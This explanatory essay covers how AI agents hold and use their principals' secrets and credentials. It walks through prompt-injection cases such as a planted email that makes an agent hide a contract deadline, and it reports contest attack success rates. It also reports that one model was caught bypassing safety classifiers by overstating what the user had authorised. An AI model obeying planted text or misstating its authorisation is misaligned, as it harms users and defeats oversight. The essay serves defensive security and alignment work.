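An agent that makes calls, signs in to websites and pays bills needs its principal's secrets, or some way to use them. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) reports that many people share their passwords with agents, and some also share keys and sign-in cookies. It also mentions insurers whose agents decide claims while signed in as human adjusters.

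### A safe word in an agent's instructions

Suppose a mother lets an AI agent answer her phone. She tells it the family's safe word, "heron", and instructs it to put through a caller who claims to be her daughter only if the caller says the word. The agent can ask on every call without panicking, better than she can, but it may not keep the word secret.

A language model receives everything as one long text, including its principal's instructions and any emails, web pages or call transcripts it is working on. The family's safe word, "Heron", is therefore in the same text as messages from strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text that the agent mistakes for its principal's instructions. An email might tell the agent to put the safe word in its reply, or a caller might give the same kind of instruction aloud.

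Such attacks have worked on real products. The OpenID Foundation cites demonstrations by Invariant Labs that extracted the keys to remote computers from two AI programs, Claude Desktop and Cursor. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that the security firm LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, into leaking credentials.

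Secrets can also leak without an attack on the agent. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a settings file, searched the computer's stored variables instead, and exposed working passwords. The companies that process an agent's text are another risk. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dragos put decoy credentials and unique web addresses in about two million prompts to popular AI services between July and November 2026, and that outsiders later used some of them. Dragos found evidence of break-ins at providers and of intermediaries reading customers' prompts without permission.

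### Keeping the secret in a separate program

The usual remedy is to keep the secret in a separate program that accepts only narrow requests from the agent. To check a safe word, the agent sends the program the word the caller gave, and the program returns yes or no. The program must also limit the number of guesses, because a deceived agent could otherwise try all 7,776 words on EFF's list in seconds. If the program locks after three wrong guesses, an attacker has a 1 in 2,592 chance of finding a word picked at random from that list.

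Passwords and keys can work similarly. A password manager can fill in a password on the right website without showing it to the agent. The OpenID Foundation describes gateways that keep companies' keys away from agents, and recommends storing credentials in protected hardware where possible. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes a method in which users enter a password or payment details on a separate trusted page, so the details never pass through the agent's software.

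| | If the agent holds the secret | If a separate program holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe word | Planted text can draw out the word | A deceived agent can only submit guesses |
| Rotating code | A thief who gets the key can compute every future code | A deceived agent can reveal only the current code |
| Signing key or passkey | A thief can copy the key and use it anywhere | A deceived agent can still request signatures |
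| Personhood credential | A thief can pose as the holder at every service | A deceived agent can still request proofs |

A yes-or-no program doesn't help when the agent has to say the word itself, for example when the daughter's agent phones her mother. If the agent used "heron", the word would no longer show that the daughter was on the line. The family could give the agent its own word, such as "otter", and agree that a caller who says "otter" may arrange dinner but not ask for money. Similarly, the OpenID Foundation's main recommendation to companies is that each agent should have its own credentials, linked to its principal, rather than borrow a person's.

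None of this stops a deceived agent from misusing credentials it is entitled to use. Suppose Nadia's agent may spend up to $400 on a hotel, and it books a terrible room for $390 because of text planted on a travel site. The separate program signs the request because it is within the limit, and the hotel's checks all succeed. Nobody has stolen the keys, so changing them would not help. Narrow permissions and short expiry times can only limit the damage. The OpenID Foundation recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes, but its members have seen companies store tokens that last four months.

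### How often agents follow planted instructions

The largest measurements come from public contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Attempts succeeded more often when people hid instructions in material from third parties than when they addressed the model directly.

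*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest devoted to planted instructions. Participants controlled one part of what an agent read, such as an email or a code comment. They had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in its final message. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to look for urgent emails. A planted marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

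The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call these results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to trigger. But even a 0.5% success rate matters when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 39% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). At that rate, an attacker who sent one email to 100,000 agents could expect about 500 to obey it.

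Newer models do better against known attacks. Anthropic published results for its Claude Fable 5.1 model in a 2026 safety report. Gray Swan, the company that runs the contests, tested the model on 1,804 attacks chosen because they worked against several models. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against the best competitor, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most other companies' models had rates between 24% and 53%.

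But results on a fixed set of attacks soon go out of date. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, 15 tries against another Claude model, Opus 5, succeeded 2.0% of the time. In the later report, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the figure was 4.8%. The Decoder also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Anthropic also reports tests of Fable 5.1, with and without extra defences, using attacks developed against its own models. One defence, called a probe, checks what the agent is about to read for planted instructions. In the browsing test, a second program also blocked dangerous actions.

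| Task | Tries per scenario | Success without extra defences | Success with them | Scenarios in which an attack still succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a desktop | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.6% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The coding attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios, an advantage that real attackers rarely have. All its successes without probes came when a separate safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 followed none of the planted instructions in the 2,826 requests it answered itself. The perfect browsing score is less conclusive than it looks, because the attackers developed those attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the new defences.

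### How an agent recognises its principal

Prompt injection works because an agent cannot reliably tell who wrote the text it is reading. If Nadia used a safe word here too, telling her agent to obey only messages that contain "magpie", anyone who saw one of those messages could copy the word into their own. Planted text might also persuade the agent to reveal the word or, like a kind grandparent, to accept an excuse for leaving it out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of the same model with fewer restrictions, was more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

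Recognising her voice would not be safer. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* that an attacker can use a cloned voice to impersonate someone authorised to command an agent that controls machinery.

Signed instructions are much harder to forge. Nadia's phone signs each instruction together with a serial number and an expiry time, and an ordinary program checks the signature before the agent sees the message. The program is necessary because a language model can't reliably do exact arithmetic on 600-digit numbers as it reads. If an attacker takes over the program, the signatures no longer protect the agent.

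A signature also covers only what Nadia wrote. If she signs "summarise my inbox", the agent must still read unsigned emails from strangers. Even a message from a genuine source may contain instructions that the source has no right to give. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a developer whose agent was making routine requests to Alibaba's cloud service in early December. Some replies contained 7,153 bytes of text with commands to send details such as the computer's login name, the agent's task and its operating instructions. The connection had a valid Alibaba certificate. Alibaba said it had sent the text to investigate suspected automated abuse and would stop sending such prompts. The developer had not supplied the information.

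Separate channels for instructions and data address this problem more directly. In the simplest version, the software labels each piece of text with its source, and developers train the model to take orders only from its principal. But the model still reads everything together and may ignore the labels. A stricter design uses two models. One sees only Nadia's instructions and makes a plan. The other reads the emails but cannot send or buy anything, and an ordinary program accepts only specific facts from it, such as a date or a price. A planted order to forward her messages then has no effect, although a planted false price still might.

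The stricter design also makes the agent less useful. If Nadia asks it to "do what my accountant's email says", it can comply only by treating the email as instructions. It could show her the steps for approval, or obey only emails the accountant has signed. Either way, it would need a list of what the accountant may ask for.

### A marked phrase for honest messages

Developers may also want AI models to know when a developer is telling them the truth. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden (2025) considers future AIs whose goals conflict with those of their developers. A developer might offer such an AI a reward for revealing its goals or helping with safety research. The AI would have good reason to doubt the offer, because developers control what it sees and often test models with invented situations.

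Finnveden proposes that each developer choose an "honesty string", a sequence of characters, and never lie to its AIs when that string is present. Unlike "heron", the string need not be secret. The developer's software would remove it from ordinary users' messages so outsiders could not use it to make lies more believable. The developer would also train its models to distrust any other phrase presented as the honesty string.

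Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops the idea into a sample company policy. It uses a pair of tags to show a model where the honest statement begins and ends. Only designated administrators could use the tags. The company would log every use and publish a compliance report each quarter.

Finnveden considers using a digital signature instead, but knows of no scheme that a language model could check without outside tools. A developer who can tamper with the AI's inputs could also tamper with those tools. The AI therefore has to rely on evidence that would be hard to fake. If a company announces its policy, later models may learn of it from years of news and discussion. Forethought would add internal records to the training data and forbid the company to remove evidence of violations.

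This is weaker than a signature, because the company that makes the promise also selects the training data. A model would have to judge that faking so much discussion was impractical or unlikely. Keeping promises made in experiments could help. Finnveden cites an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal to reveal its disagreement with its training, and kept the main commitments. But the original instructions contained false statements about that training, so Finnveden suggests that future experiments specify which statements the model can rely on.

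There are several other objections:

- If a company used the tags routinely, a model might infer that messages without them were lies. Forethought would therefore reserve them for rare occasions when trust is especially important.
- The company can't filter what people type into a copy of the model that they run themselves.
- Safety testers sometimes need to try every possible deception. Both proposals would allow them to lie inside the tags, but only to models trained not to trust the tags.
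- Publishing the tags would give models more evidence that the policy was real, but would also help people who found a way around the filter.
- The tags rule out deliberate lies but not honest mistakes, and a company could still break a promise that it meant when it made it.

As a partial answer to the last problem, Finnveden suggests compensating AIs that lose out because they helped people, especially AIs that someone deceived. Companies would have to keep copies of the models, and the compensation would mean little to an AI that cared only about the coming year.

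### Asking for approval every time, or hardly ever

A person can catch some of an agent's mistakes by reviewing its actions before approving them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that one user may have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, and that people who face constant requests will approve them without reading. If Nadia's agents asked 200 times a day and she spent ten seconds on each request, she would spend 33 minutes a day on them. If they asked only about purchases over $100, she would have time to read each request, but a deceived agent could make ten payments of $99 without asking unless there were also a limit on the daily total.

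*Identity Management for Agentic AI* proposes three middle courses:

- The user or an administrator sets limits in advance, for example on spending or on the kinds of data an agent may read, and software enforces them.
- The user approves a general aim, such as booking a trip, and the system turns it into a set of narrow permissions.
- Software assesses the risk of each action. It allows routine ones and sends a request to the user's phone for unusual ones.

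Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, now uses a related method by default. In its "auto mode", probes check incoming content and a classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions, so the user doesn't have to approve every step. The browsing test, where none of 1,100 attempted attacks succeeded, is the best evidence here that software can take over some of this work. It does not show how many harmless actions the classifier blocked, or how much more carefully people read the remaining requests.

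The wording of an approval request matters as well as its timing. Dziemian and colleagues found that a deceived agent can give a harmless-sounding account of what it has done, so its summary is a poor basis for approval. A separate program should show the approver the actual recipient, amount and action. Hatami and colleagues add that attackers could use deepfakes to persuade the approver.

The model also must not be able to approve its own actions. Anthropic's monitoring caught rare cases in which Fable 5.1 bypassed safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. If the separate program releases money only after receiving a signed approval from Nadia's phone, the model can't get a payment released by overstating what she authorised.

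### One person with a hundred agents

Nadia's personhood credential gives her the pseudonym 13 at the forum. If a hundred agents request proofs from her phone, they will all appear as 13, so they count as one person and have one vote. But they can write far more than she could. The forum could limit this by allowing each pseudonym 20 posts a day, which all her agents would have to share.

The limit applies to each site separately. Nadia could never take part in 1,000 forums by herself, but her agents could, and each forum would correctly count her as one person. Personhood credentials prevent one person from posing as many people on one site, but not from being active on almost every site. A site that wants evidence that a person is paying attention, not just that they exist, could ask for a fingerprint or face check before a vote. That would show that Nadia was present, though an agent might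 still have told her how to vote.

Lending the credential also weakens her privacy. The forum and the marketplace cannot connect her two pseudonyms, but the company that runs her agents may see both. She could reduce this risk by using different companies or running the agents on her own computer.

### An agent with its principal's voice

Some people will want an agent to speak in a copy of their voice. The listener then needs to know whether the voice's owner authorized the call, which a synthetic-voice detector cannot determine.

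In *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026), Gerstner, of the US National Security Agency, tries to identify who is controlling a cloned voice from their manner of speaking. The method applies to software that turns one person's live speech into another voice. Gerstner made test recordings from 46 people, each of whom drove a clone of their own voice and clones of everyone else's. An existing speaker recognition model mostly responded to how the voice sounded. Preliminary results suggested that, after further training, the model could identify the person behind the clone.

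This would not work for an agent that turns text into speech, because there is no human speaker whose habits the software could recognise. The listener can check with the principal, as with any other agent's call. Even an agent authorised to use someone's voice should say at the start that it is an AI. Otherwise, a mother who often hears her daughter's agent speak in her daughter's voice may get used to trusting synthetic copies of it, including a swindler's. The family could agree that agents never use a relative's voice to ask for money.

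### Who bears the loss when the credentials were valid

When Nadia's agent books the terrible $390 room, the hotel has a strong claim to the money if it did not plant the text, because it checked the delegation and the booking was within the limit. Making Nadia pay would give her a reason to set narrow limits, but she could not have seen or prevented the attack. The developer is better placed to improve the agent's defences. The travel site could also have removed the planted text. The attacker should pay if anyone can find them.

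The developer could guarantee its agents' purchases. If planted text spoiled one booking in 10,000, at an average loss of $400, the guarantee would cost about four cents per booking. But many losses might come at once, because one planted message can deceive thousands of agents on the same day. The developer would need reserves or insurance for such an attack, and would probably cap each claim.

Any such arrangement needs records of what happened. Along with the agent's own credentials, a record of what it read could show whether it followed planted text, misunderstood Nadia, or did what she asked. That record could include emails she might not want the hotel to see, so an independent party may have to examine it.
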